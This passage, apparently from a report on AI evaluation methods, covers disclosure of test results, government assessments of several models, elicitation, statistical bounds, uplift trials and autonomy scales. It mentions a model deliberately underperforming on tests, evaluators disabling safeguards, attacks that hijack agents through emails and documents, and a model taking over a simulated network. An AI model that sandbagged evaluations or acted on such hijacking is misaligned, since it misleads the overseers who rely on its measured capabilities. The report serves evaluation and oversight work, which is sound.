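- a copy of the order system with the same records in it
- the method used to calculate the margin of error
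- the claim-by-claim results and transcripts

*What information should AI evaluators share?*, a guide on the website of Canada's innovation department (ISED), recommends disclosing most of this, along with the purpose of the test, how far people checked the automated grades, and the evaluator's relationship with the developer. Knowing that relationship helps a reader decide whether the test is worth rerunning.

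A complete description can still go out of date. The National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA) tested whether language models steer homebuyers toward different neighbourhoods by race, using another model as the judge. In its *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), NFHA warns that a provider may withdraw the judge model, which breaks the test. A provider can also withdraw the model under test. If the evaluator has kept the transcripts, a later team can at least regrade the old answers with a new judge.

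### How much developers publish

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities compile, scores developers on 100 indicators of what they disclose about how they build a model, what it can do and how people use it. In the December 2025 edition, 13 companies averaged 40 points, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The two averages are not directly comparable, because the researchers had changed some indicators and added companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek. IBM's score suggests that a company can disclose nearly everything on the list.

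The index covers much besides testing, and companies disclosed least about training data, computing power and what happens after release. The 2025 AI Agent Index, which another academic team published in February 2026, is more relevant to the refund agent. The team studied 30 prominent agents through public documents and correspondence with their developers. It found no published results from internal safety tests for 25 of them, and no information about third-party testing for 23. It classed 13 as having frontier levels of autonomy, and the developers of only four of those had disclosed any safety evaluation of the agent itself.

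These figures cover only what developers publish, so they don't distinguish a developer that tests carefully and keeps the results private from one that doesn't test. They are also about a year old, and many of the products have changed. Even so, a retailer choosing an agent probably shouldn't expect to find the agent's safety results online. It would do better to ask for them in the contract, including the item-level results and the settings.

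Lack of transparency about AI risk measurement was a problem before agents. At a 2024 workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025), Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology named two recurring challenges in measuring AI risk: a lack of transparency about how organisations carry out their measurements, and doubt about whether they use the right metrics. Readers need to know how the measurements were carried out to judge whether the metrics are right.

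### What NIST's centre publishes

Government evaluators disclose selectively too. By 5 May 2026, NIST's centre had completed more than 40 evaluations under its agreements with developers, some on models that were still unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The centre's news list, which may be incomplete, shows six model assessments, only three of which cover tests from before that date. Five of the six are of Chinese models, and the other is a joint test with the British institute from when the centre was still the US AI Safety Institute.

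The assessments of Chinese models may not be among the 40, because NIST counted work that its agreements with developers made possible. Either way, the public has probably seen results from only a small fraction of the centre's evaluations.

There are good reasons to withhold some of this. Developers often give the centre versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed, and the agreements allow testing in classified environments. A detailed account of how such a model helped plan an attack could help an attacker. The agreements are also voluntary, so a developer that expected bad publicity might stop sharing unreleased models, and the government would then know less.

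These reasons don't cover everything. Slides from NIST (2026) show that the centre also runs automated tests of mathematics, general reasoning and software engineering, and publishing a released model's mathematics score would hardly endanger anyone. The centre has even published results on offensive hacking, in its joint assessment of Kimi K3, where NIST charts several models' success at building working attacks. A headline score therefore doesn't seem too dangerous to release in itself. However, anyone can download and test an open model such as DeepSeek V4, so a public report on one reveals less than a report on a closed American model would.

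In June 2026, the Trump administration reportedly told the centre to stop publishing reports on the capabilities of leading models (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). The centre later published assessments of Kimi K3 and of two models from the Chinese company Z.ai. In November, the Associated Press reported that the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research (ABC News, 2026, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*), but NIST released the centre's draft on uplift about two weeks later. The centre therefore still publishes testing guidance, while results for American models remain largely private.

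The rules for federal testing are also hard to find. The administration has a voluntary framework for testing AI models but had not released it by mid-October, so it was unclear which models the framework covers and who may read it (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*). The non-profit Protect Democracy Project sued for documents under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the government in September. But the administration then declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

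Secrecy also makes it hard to judge whether outside evaluations do any good. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* uses public evidence to examine how companies respond to them. Such a study would probably miss successes in which an evaluator reported a flaw privately and the company fixed it without announcing the fix.

### What civil-society groups and industry asked for

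NIST did not plan to publish the comments it received on AI 800-2, so outsiders mainly know the ones that commenters posted themselves. One is the NFHA's letter of 31 March 2026, which 17 other civil-rights and civil-society organisations signed. The letter is mostly about what to test. The signatories argue that a well-run evaluation can miss the most important harms if its objectives do not include discrimination.

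The letter's signatories also want evaluators in areas such as housing, lending and employment to break down results by protected class, such as race, sex or disability. Suppose the refund agent wrongly rejects 4% of honest claims. If one customer in eight writes in a second language, the rate could be 3% for native speakers and 11% for everyone else. A report that gave only the overall rate would hide this difference, even if the margin of error were small.

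NFHA and the other signatories want NIST to "require" several of these practices. NIST can't do so through voluntary guidance, though a regulator or a public buyer could adopt the same text as a requirement. The letter also calls for several evaluation methods in high-stakes areas. In NFHA's housing test, people who checked the raw data found invented answers and broken prompt templates that the automated scoring had missed.

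Industry has tended to prefer flexibility. TechNet (2025), a trade group of technology executives, welcomed NIST's decision not to mandate particular methods in its earlier outline for a testing standard. But it asked for a shared library of metrics with exact mathematical definitions, arguing that calling a system "robust" or "fair" is not enough. Companies could then compare vendors more easily, and each organisation could still choose the metrics that suited its risks and legal duties.

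This would be an improvement over the case of the two shops whose results nobody could compare, but a vendor could still choose the metric on which its product looks best. Requiring every vendor of customer-service agents to report the same five metrics would prevent that, but it is close to the kind of prescription that TechNet was glad NIST had avoided.

### Openness and secret test items

The NFHA wants publicly available evaluation frameworks for areas such as housing and lending, and TechNet similarly suggests that AI providers share data and test sets. Publishing test items would let anyone inspect them and repeat the test, but the items could then contaminate models' training data.

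ISED recommends openness by default, with different levels of detail for different readers. The public gets enough to understand the result. Trusted bodies, such as governments and designated evaluators, can see more sensitive material under controls, and the developer may get full details of any weakness in order to fix it. For a dangerous dataset, the evaluator can publish how it built and checked the items, perhaps with a few invented examples.

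Evaluators can also publish part of a test set and keep the rest private. If they divide the items at random, a model that hasn't seen either part should do about equally well on both. Suppose it scores 92% on 200 public items and 80% on 200 hidden ones. The 12-point gap is about three and a half times its standard error, which is strong evidence of contamination. With only 20 hidden items, the same gap would be little more than one standard error, and evaluators couldn't tell contamination from chance.

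Holding back only a few items is therefore not much use. ISED gives another reason to keep most of a test set private: developers can use the released items to generate similar training data. Evaluators still disagree about how much to withhold.

ISED proposes that impartial third parties, including the members of the International Network, hold the hidden items, and NIST already keeps its AITE test data secret in this way. This works only if outsiders trust the holder. The Associated Press story, also published as PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), reported that officials at NIST's centre had been asked to report informally to a White House office. That is a reason to prefer tests that two countries run together, as the British and American centres did with Kimi K3, though it doesn't show that anyone altered a result.

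Software may reduce the trust required. NIST's centre has a research agreement with OpenMined, a non-profit whose PySyft software lets researchers analyse data without seeing or copying it, according to Executive Gov's *NIST’s CAISI Collaborates With OpenMined to Develop Privacy-Preserving Methods for AI Evaluations*. In principle, an outside statistician could use it to recalculate a margin of error from hidden results, but judging the quality of the items without reading them would still be hard.

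Outsiders can avoid the problem by writing their own tests, if the developer lets them. The National Academies record that at the 2024 workshop, Arvind Narayanan of Princeton called for more transparency from companies or "safe harbors" for external researchers who test commercial systems. With that protection, a second team could write 400 new false claims and run them on the refund agent without seeing the first firm's items. If it also found that the agent pays about 10% of false claims, that would be better evidence than a rerun of the old claims, because the result would no longer depend on one employee's idea of a fraudster. The team would still need the vendor to disclose which version of the model it had tested.

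## Whether tests can establish what a general-purpose model can do

The main criticism of the frameworks is that the kind of testing they call for can't establish what a general-purpose model can do. Two teams may test a refund agent with separate sets of false claims and agree closely on how often it pays them. Neither team will learn whether the model inside the agent can break into a computer network, because neither has a reason to test for that. But the developer sells the same model to thousands of other businesses, some of whose customers may want to use it to break into networks.

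### The argument from open-ended use

The criticism is based on the premise that, under the frameworks, an organisation measures a system against the uses and risks it has mapped. This fairly describes most of the texts. MEASURE takes its list of risks from MAP, and the European Act requires a provider to test a high-risk system against its intended purpose. NIST's TEVV-Athlon draft goes further, because each organisation designs the evaluation around its own objectives. The EU code is a partial exception because it names capabilities that a developer should consider whatever its customers do with the model.

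Critics add that a general-purpose model has no fixed list of uses, because people can ask it for anything they can put into words. Even a complete list of its skills would not show everything it can do, because people combine skills. Fifty skills make 1,225 pairs and 19,600 groups of three, and testing each skill separately does not establish whether a model can use three of them in a row. The refund agent can read a photograph, search the order system and write a persuasive message. The retailer wants all three skills, but together they might also let a stranger find out where a customer lives.

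The argument also depends on the premise that a result from one kind of task does not automatically hold for another. NIST's staff accept this. Keller, Steed and Bergman write that some evaluation results are "unjustifiably generalized". Generalized accuracy, which NIST's statisticians recommend for some purposes, extends a score only to more items of the same kind.

If all of this is true, no finite set of context-bound tests can show what a general-purpose model can do. That seems right if it means that tests can't show everything the model can do, but the same is true of people. No set of exams shows everything a graduate can do, and employers manage without a complete list. Regulators usually have a narrower question, such as whether a model can attack a bank's network without help, and a finite set of tests can provide a good deal of evidence about that.

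One clean success proves that a model can do a task. It is harder to show that a model can't do a task, which is what a developer usually wants to show before a release, because even after a hundred failures somebody else might get the model to succeed.

### The Berkeley profile

One reply is that, although NIST's general text ties measurement to a use, a supplement can apply the same four functions to a model before anyone has chosen a use for it. The fullest attempt is *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025), from the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at the University of California, Berkeley. It keeps NIST's numbering but is written mainly for the developers of large models.

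Under Map 1.1, the developer identifies the model's uses and its reasonably foreseeable misuses, such as help with cyber, chemical or biological weapons. Under Map 5.1, it considers harms that don't depend on any particular customer, such as the model's ability to manipulate or deceive people, or a fault that appears in many products at once because they all share the model. Under Measure 1.1, it runs capability benchmarks and has red teams interact extensively with the model to look for dangerous abilities and other unplanned properties. Under Measure 1.1 and 3.2, it keeps risks that it can't yet measure on its list. Under Manage 1.1, it uses all of this in deciding whether to go ahead with a major stage of development or release.

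Barrett and colleagues also address the two shops' inability to test the model for hacking. Under Govern 2.1, an organisation takes on the risk management work for which it has much better information or ability than others in the supply chain. The developer would therefore test for hacking, and the retailer would test for wrong refunds.

Red teams also weaken the premise about the open list, because they can look for problems without a list of uses. They will find only what their members think to try in the time they have, and the developer still decides what is "reasonably foreseeable" and sets its own thresholds for unacceptable risk. But a developer that follows the profile has to look for dangerous abilities even if no customer has asked about them, which NIST's general framework doesn't ensure.

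Barrett and colleagues tried out their guidance on foundation models that had already been released. Such a trial can show whether a developer could carry out the steps and where the instructions are unclear. It is much weaker evidence that the steps would uncover a capability the developer had missed. Testing that would require one team to follow the guidance before a release, another to follow only the general framework, and someone to check a year later what each had overlooked.

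The profile is also becoming outdated. Version 1.1, from January 2025, doesn't cover agentic systems or methods for interpreting what happens inside a large model, which it leaves to future versions. Its discussion of tests does include a newer concern, that a model may deliberately underperform.

### CAISI's tests of two Chinese models

A government centre can go further and test the model itself, regardless of customers' contexts. The centre also chooses the tests, so the developer has no discretion over them.

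In April 2026, CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download and run it. The centre used nine benchmarks in five domains. It had committed itself to the suite in advance, so it couldn't pick the tests on which the model looked weak. It ran the model on rented servers with the settings DeepSeek recommends. These were the results, as the percentage of tasks solved:

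| Domain | Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.4 mini | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71 | 32 | 46 | 32 (estimated from part of the set) |
| Software | SWE-Bench Verified | 81 | 73 | 79 | 74 |
| Software | PortBench | 78 | 41 | 60 | 44 |
| Science | FrontierScience | 79 | 74 | 72 | 74 |
| Science | GPQA-Diamond | 96 | 87 | 91 | 90 |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 | 79 | – | 63 | 46 |
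| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME-2025 | 100 | 90 | 92 | 97 |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96 | 93 | 95 | 96 |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 99 | 92 | 94 | 96 |

CTF-Archive-Diamond has 285 difficult hacking puzzles. SWE-Bench Verified tests whether a model can fix real bugs in public software. PortBench, which CAISI built and keeps private, tests whether it can rewrite command-line programs in another programming language. CAISI concluded that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the best American models. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, it had performed as well as models that were about two months old.

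To turn the scores into one figure in months, CAISI used an approach based on item response theory, which exam researchers developed to estimate each student's ability and each question's difficulty from the same answers. As in the statistical model from NIST AI 800-3, the gap between a model's ability and a task's difficulty determines the odds of success. CAISI expressed ability in points, so that a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. GPT-5.5 had 1,260 points and DeepSeek V4 Pro had 800. The 460-point gap multiplies the odds by $10^{460/400}$, or about 14, so on a task that DeepSeek solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

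This method can be used to answer the premise about transfer. If a single number per model predicts success on tasks as different as algebra and hacking, then test results are also evidence about tasks outside the test. CAISI chose this version of the method partly because it predicted results well.

The table suggests that the prediction is only partly accurate. Opus 4.6 had 999 points, which should give it about three times DeepSeek's odds of success on every kind of task. It was well ahead on hacking, PortBench and abstract reasoning, but DeepSeek scored slightly higher on FrontierScience and all three mathematics tests. Those leads could easily be due to chance, but Opus showed no sign of a threefold advantage on these tests.

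In July, the centre tested another Chinese open-weight model, GLM-5.2. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers the model's safeguards and its resistance to hijacking as well as its capabilities, and gives a standard error with each capability score. Here are four of the benchmarks:

| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 21.4 ± 0.9 | 38.1 ± 1.1 | 40.7 ± 1.1 | 57.2 ± 1.1 |
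| CTF-Archive-Diamond | 39.3 ± 2.9 | 48.4 ± 3.0 | 70.5 ± 2.7 | 65.6 ± 2.8 |
| PortBench | 41.7 ± 4.5 | 60.7 ± 4.0 | 78.0 ± 2.6 | 80.1 ± 2.5 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 91.4 ± 2.0 | 90.9 ± 2.0 | 95.5 ± 1.5 | 92.9 ± 1.8 |

The first two benchmarks both test hacking. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 score nearly the same on ExploitBench but are 22 points apart on the puzzles. An evaluator who had run only ExploitBench would have thought the two models about equally good at hacking, and would have been wrong about a closely related kind of task. The result would probably be an even worse guide to less similar tasks.

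The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) also tested GLM-5.2. On narrow cyber tasks, it performed like Opus 4.6, from February 2026, which agrees with CAISI's estimate of its cyber abilities. On longer attacks against simulated networks, it performed only like the older Opus 4.5. The agreement between the two centres is good evidence that the narrow result is sound, but the weaker performance on longer attacks is a reason not to generalise too far from it.

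Ability at one task tends to go with ability at others, so the premise about transfer is too strong if it means that a score gives no information about other tasks. A test suite that covers five domains is much more informative than one that covers only refunds. But the exceptions are large and hard to predict, so an evaluator can't assume that a model's untested dangerous abilities match its tested ones.

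### Elicitation, step by step

CAISI's figures also depend on how well the centre got each model to perform. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, describes this work, called elicitation, as an experimental process in which the evaluator makes one change after another to measure the capability better. CAISI's work on GLM-5.2 illustrates most of the steps.

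1. The evaluator decides whose use of the model the test should reflect. A retailer wants to know how the agent performs with the settings it will actually use. A national security agency wants to know what a skilled attacker could get out of the same model, so it has to try harder.
2. The evaluator checks that the model is running properly. CAISI reproduced Z.ai's published scores on two benchmarks, partly because it was running a compressed version of the model. It chose that version because Z.ai appears to serve it to its own users.
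3. The evaluator reads transcripts from a few items, looking for misread instructions, formatting errors and refusals.
4. The evaluator deals with the refusals. A model that declines to write an attack scores zero on the task, however good it is at writing attacks. For the capability tests, CAISI used versions of the American models with the developers' system-level safeguards switched off.
5. The evaluator improves the prompt, tools and budget, using items that will not count toward the final score. On the mathematics benchmarks, CAISI used a prompt from Z.ai that asks for an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence figure. Without it, GLM-5.2's scores were 5–10% lower.
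6. The evaluator fixes the settings and runs the remaining items.

The budget in the fifth step can matter as much as the prompt. CAISI sets it in "weighted tokens", which count an agent's output at full weight, new input at 23%, and all input, including everything the agent rereads, at 2%. Suppose an agent repairing a program writes 100,000 tokens and reads 200,000 tokens of new material, but rereads its growing history at every step, for a total input of 20 million. Its weighted total is 100,000 + 46,000 + 400,000, or 546,000, which exceeds CAISI's limit of 500,000 for SWE-Bench Verified. The agent fails the task mostly because of rereading, though an attacker willing to pay a little more would have let it finish.

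### Why a score is a lower bound

An evaluator can try only some of the possible ways of running a model. Let $S$ be all the set-ups that anyone could use, $T$ the ones the evaluator tried, and $p(s)$ the model's true success rate with set-up $s$. Then

$$\max_{s \in T} p(s) \;\le\; \max_{s \in S} p(s),$$

because the best of a few can't be better than the best of all. The left side is what a well-run test estimates, and the right side is the model's capability in the sense of what it can do when somebody sets it up to do its best. More elicitation raises the left side or leaves it where it was. No amount of it shows that the two sides are equal.

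For an open-weight model, $S$ also includes changing the model. Anyone who has the weights can try to remove its tendency to refuse, and CAISI did not test versions altered this way. Further training can do more. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026, about four weeks after CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.2. According to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), which quotes the company's announcement, the new model has the same base as the old one and "every gain comes from post-training", the training that follows a model's initial training on a large body of text. GLM-5.2's base could therefore support more capability than CAISI measured in July, although it took a company with the necessary data, computing power and skill to develop that capability.

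Luck, an over-tuned prompt, cheating or contamination can push a model's observed score above its true success rate. The score is a lower bound on capability only after the evaluator has allowed for sampling error and ruled out the other causes.

Regulators and developers sometimes need an upper bound on what a model can do. They can reasonably approximate one by having the evaluator try about as hard as a real attacker would, with similar money, tools and time. If the evaluator fails, that suggests such an attacker would fail too. The EU code's requirement to match the capabilities of misusers relies on this reasoning. The estimate holds only until attackers find a better method than the evaluator did, which may not take long for a downloadable model.

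### No successes in 60 attempts

Suppose the developer of the refund agent's model has it attempt 60 different break-ins, chosen at random from a large collection, and it fails every time. If its true success rate on such tasks is $p$, the probability of 60 failures is $(1-p)^{60}$. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which that probability falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^{60} = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/60} \approx 0.049.$$

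The developer can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the success rate is below about 5%. Dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives nearly the same answer. The limit applies only to the tasks, prompt, tools and budget used in the test. It does not cover a different kind of break-in or a better set-up, so reporting that "the model cannot break into networks" would go beyond what the developer tested.

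Five per cent is also a high success rate if failure has no consequences. An attacker who can make 100 independent attempts, each with a 4.9% chance of success, has a more than 99% chance of succeeding at least once. The developer would need about 3,000 attempts without a success to lower the upper limit to 0.1%.

The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent, and evaluators often break this assumption by repeating tasks. If the developer had used six tasks and run each ten times, it would still have 60 failures. But if the model either can do a task or can't, repeating it adds no information. The developer then has only six observations, and the upper limit on the share of such tasks that the model can do is $1 - 0.05^{1/6}$, or about 39%.

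Real evaluations face the same difficulty. In the joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3, which NIST published in July, the model attempted to exploit 41 flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. It never reached the most serious outcome, in which an attacker can run any code on the target. The most capable models reached it on 20 of the 41 tasks on average. The comparison is convincing because all the models faced the same flaws and the gap is far too large to be due to chance. But Kimi K3's score alone is consistent with a success rate of up to about 7%, and it doesn't show how the model would do against software that is easier to exploit than Chrome.

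In the same assessment, Kimi K3 tried ten times to take over a simulated company network and succeeded once. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. If the model's true success rate is 10%, ten attempts would produce no successes about 35% of the time. Had that happened, the two centres would have reported that no attempt succeeded, and many readers would have wrongly concluded that the model couldn't do it. The network had no active defenders, so the result doesn't show that Kimi K3 could take over a well-protected one.

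How well GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking depended on the test. CAISI tried 31 publicly available attacks meant to hijack the model while it worked through emails, calendar entries and documents. None worked, and a retailer that saw only this result might have thought its agent was immune. CAISI also used an automated system that kept developing new attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 withstood more rounds of these than other open-weight models, but fewer than the American models.

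### Tests that every leading model passes

Zero successes leave an evaluator unsure how weak a model is, and near-perfect scores leave them unsure how strong it is. This second problem, called saturation, was common in 2026. On OTIS-AIME-2025, a set of 30 advanced school mathematics problems, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro were three points apart, a difference of one problem. On GPQA-Diamond, which tests graduate-level science, Mythos Preview scored 92.9% and GLM-5.2 scored 91.4%, a difference well within the margin of error. But on ExploitBench, which was not saturated, Mythos Preview scored more than two and a half times as high as GLM-5.2.

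The two models would seem about equally capable if they were compared only on GPQA-Diamond. When scores are close to the maximum, mistakes in the test may also explain much of the difference between them, since a model that knows the subject will be marked wrong wherever the answer key is wrong.

A saturated test is still useful. CAISI used GPQA-Diamond to check its set-up. If GLM-5.2 had scored 70% on the centre's servers instead of close to Z.ai's published figure, the likely cause would have been a fault in the servers. A developer can also use such a test after an update to check that the new version hasn't lost an ability the old one had. If the items are sound and the models haven't seen them, a high score still proves that the models can do those tasks, though it doesn't show how much more they can do.

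A test of a dangerous capability can still matter for safety after every leading model passes it. Suppose a developer has argued for two years that its models are safe to release because they fail a test of planning a cyberattack. Once every leading model passes, the test is useless for ranking them, but the developer can no longer use failure as its argument for safety. It has to rely on safeguards or on a harder test that the model still fails. Capability researchers normally replace saturated tests with harder ones. In a safety argument, this amounts to changing the standard for release, and the developer should have to explain why the old standard no longer matters.

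### Tests that a model may have seen

Contamination is harder to detect than saturation because a contaminated score looks like any other. The 2026 evaluations show possible signs of it. DeepSeek V4 Pro was 5 points behind Opus 4.6 on the public SWE-Bench Verified but 16 points behind on the private PortBench. Similarly, Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 for coding, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

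One explanation is that the Chinese models had trained on the public problems or on very similar ones. However, GPT-5.4 mini, a smaller American model, shows almost exactly the same pattern as DeepSeek V4 Pro, scoring 6 points below Opus 4.6 on the public test and 19 below on the private one. Unless GPT-5.4 mini had also trained on such problems, PortBench may just be better at separating strong models from middling ones. The developers may also have chosen to report the benchmarks on which their models did best, which would make the models look stronger even if they had never trained on the test problems.

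CAISI's results show that a developer's public scores can be a poor guide to performance on new tasks, but they don't establish why. To isolate the effect of contamination, an evaluator would need new test items of the same kind and difficulty as the public ones.

Keeping test items secret, as NIST does in its AITE programme, prevents contamination only while they stay secret. ARC-AGI-2's test set is "semi-private" because its owners may have exposed the tasks to a limited number of outsiders. Each time an evaluator runs a private test through a company's servers, the company receives the questions. CAISI could avoid this with DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 by downloading them, but it had to query the American models through cloud services.

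### Uplift studies

All these tests measure what a model does when software or an evaluator gives it a task. The risk of misuse may depend more on how much the model adds to what a person can do. An uplift study measures this by comparing people who have the model with people who have only the usual alternatives, such as internet search.

NIST's November draft, SP 2400-801, gives guidance on such studies. They are a partial answer to the argument from open-ended use because participants can find their own ways of using the model. The evaluator has to specify the outcome, such as a working piece of malicious code, but doesn't have to guess which combination of the model's skills will produce it. An ordinary benchmark would need a separate item for each combination.

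The usual design is a randomised controlled trial (RCT), the method that medical researchers use to test drugs. Suppose a developer recruits 60 people with no hacking experience and gives them two days to break into a practice network. A random half may use only the internet, and the other half may use the model as well. Six of the 30 succeed without the model and 12 of the 30 with it. The model appears to have doubled the success rate, from 20% to 40%. But the 20-point difference has a standard error of

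$$\sqrt{\frac{0.2 \times 0.8}{30} + \frac{0.4 \times 0.6}{30}} \approx 0.115,$$

so the 95% confidence interval runs from about –3 to +43 points. The developer can't rule out that the model made no difference, or that it tripled the success rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of this size, it would need about 80 people in each group.

Small trials of this kind are risky to use as evidence of safety, because a study that is too small will most likely find "no significant uplift" even if the model helps a great deal. A developer should report the upper end of the interval as well as the lack of significance. In the example, an honest summary would be that the model may have added as much as 43 points.

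*RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei et al., 2026) discusses the methodological problems of these trials, which go beyond sample size. Participants with two days and a small payment may not try as hard as a criminal with six months. Beginners may gain a lot from a model that adds nothing for an expert, or the reverse, so the result depends on whom the developer recruits. The most informative experiment on biological weapons would be unethical, so researchers have to use harmless laboratory tasks and argue that they are similar enough. The comparison group also changes over time. An internet search in 2026 often includes an AI-written answer, so the measured uplift from a new model could shrink while the total help available to an attacker grows.

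Recruiting 160 people, training them and grading their work can easily take months, and by then the developer may have released another model. Developers will also be planning their next trials before NIST finalizes its guidance.

Each trial also measures uplift for only one outcome. A study of break-ins doesn't measure uplift in fraud or in making toxins, so somebody still has to decide which outcomes are worth several months of work. In every such trial, a person chooses the goal, reads the model's answers and decides what to do next. Kimi K3 took over its simulated network with no one in that role, so an uplift study would have been the wrong test for it.

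## Grading autonomy by levels

Frameworks for AI agents usually assign each agent an autonomy level, with more oversight at higher levels. Engineers drew up a similar ten-level scale for remotely operated undersea equipment decades ago, and the car industry also grades self-driving systems by level. Levels are quick to assign and easy to explain to a board, and a company can set rules once per level instead of negotiating them for every new agent.

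Suppose the retailer with the refund agent adds a second agent to buy packaging and office supplies. The new agent may place orders of up to $500 by itself, and a clerk must approve larger orders.

### Automation and autonomy in ISO/IEC 22989

ISO/IEC 22989, published in 2022, defines the vocabulary for ISO's other AI standards. It calls a system autonomous only if the system can change its own goals or its intended range of uses without outside intervention, control or oversight, and it classes anything less as a degree of automation.

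| Level | Meaning | The retailer's purchasing |
|---|---|---|
| 0, no automation | The operator fully controls the system | A clerk orders everything by hand |
| 1, assistance | The system assists the operator | Software suggests what to reorder |
| 2, partial automation | Some sub-functions run by themselves, under outside control | Software fills in the form and the clerk sends it |
| 3, conditional automation | The system performs a specific job while someone stands ready to take over | Software orders while the clerk watches |
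| 4, high automation | The system does parts of its mission without intervention | Software orders routine supplies alone |
| 5, full automation | The system can do its whole mission without intervention | Software orders everything alone |
| 6, autonomy | The system can change its goals or its domain of use | Software starts buying advertising without permission |

The $500 agent is at level 4. Without the limit it would be at level 5, but it still wouldn't be autonomous in ISO's sense, because it couldn't give itself a different job. Most agent frameworks therefore use "autonomy" for what ISO calls automation. A vendor could truthfully tell a buyer that its agent is "not autonomous under ISO/IEC 22989" even if nobody supervises it.

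### Berkeley's six levels

Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity left agents out of its profile for general-purpose models. In February 2026, it published a separate *Agentic AI Risk-Management Standards Profile*, by Nada Madkour, Jessica Newman and four colleagues, which extends NIST's framework. According to PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site, the profile has six levels of autonomy, from L0, where a person directly controls the system, to L5, where the agent is fully autonomous and users only observe.

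Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, describe the same top level and four below it, each defined by the role that remains for the user. Berkeley's middle levels probably follow theirs:

- **L1, operator.** The user plans the work and the agent helps on request.
- **L2, collaborator.** Both plan and carry out tasks, and the user can take over at any time.
- **L3, consultant.** The agent plans and acts, but asks the user for expertise and preferences.
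- **L4, approver.** The agent turns to the user only in specified risky situations.
- **L5, observer.** The user can watch the agent and stop it in an emergency.

Berkeley's voluntary profile recommends enhanced oversight at L4 and L5, including an emergency shutdown, comprehensive activity logs and permissions tied to people's roles. Other safeguards depend on what the agent does. For example, high-risk or anomalous actions should trigger human review. The profile also recommends that companies buying agents have the vendor disclose each agent's level of autonomy.

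That disclosure is useful only if the buyer knows which scale the vendor used. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria and benchmarks, distinguishes scales based on how well an agent performs tasks, on its role towards the user, and on the user's role. The Cloud Security Alliance has proposed another scale, modelled on the levels for self-driving cars.

The same level number can mean very different things on different scales. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) studied agents that sent email, managed files and ran commands on a computer on their own. It placed them at L2 on Mirsky's scale, which also runs from L0 to L5, because L3 requires an agent to recognise when a task is beyond it and hand over to a person, which these agents couldn't reliably do. On Feng's scale, an agent that acts without involving its user is at L5. A buyer told only that an agent is "level 2" can't tell whether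 a person works closely with it or whether it can't reliably recognise when it needs help.

### The OCC's tiers and TrustX ARC

Some schemes treat autonomy as one input to a broader risk grade. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, issued a framework for its examiners on 4 November 2026. The framework fills a gap in existing guidance. In April, US banking agencies had excluded generative and agentic AI from their model risk guidance, according to *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026).

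The OCC suggests classifying a system by the consequences of failure, how much agency the bank transfers to it and how much human oversight it has. Technical sophistication matters less, so a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) lists further factors, including reversibility, data sensitivity and the scope of the system's permissions. The framework creates no enforceable requirements, and the OCC calls its tiering method illustrative, so a bank could defend a different method to its examiner.

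As written, the Responsible AI Institute's scheme leaves less to judgement. In *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, by Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026), an assessor scores an agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, including autonomy, the actions the agent may take, the number of people a failure could affect, and how easily someone can undo the agent's actions. The assessor also picks a level from L1 to L5 on Feng's scale.

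| | Berkeley profile | OCC framework | TrustX ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | The division of control between people and the agent | Consequences, transfer of agency, oversight and other factors | Twelve scores and a level of autonomy |
| Rule | The organisation assigns a level | Judgement, with an illustrative method for setting tiers | Any score of 3, or L5, puts the agent in the top tier |
| Output | L0 to L5, with extra oversight at L4 and L5 | A risk tier to guide controls and supervision | Tier 1, 2 or 3, with suggested controls for each |

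ARC also calculates the average score, which Liu and colleagues say helps to separate low risk from medium risk. Under the published rule, it can't. An agent is in Tier 1 if all its scores are 1 and the average is below 1.5, and in Tier 2 if its highest score is 2 or the average is at least 1.5. But if all the scores are 1, the average is also 1, and it can't reach 1.5 unless at least one score is 2 or 3. If $s_1$ to $s_{12}$ are the scores, the tier is simply

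$$T = \begin{cases} 3 & \text{if the agent is at L5} \\ \max(s_1, \dots, s_{12}) & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

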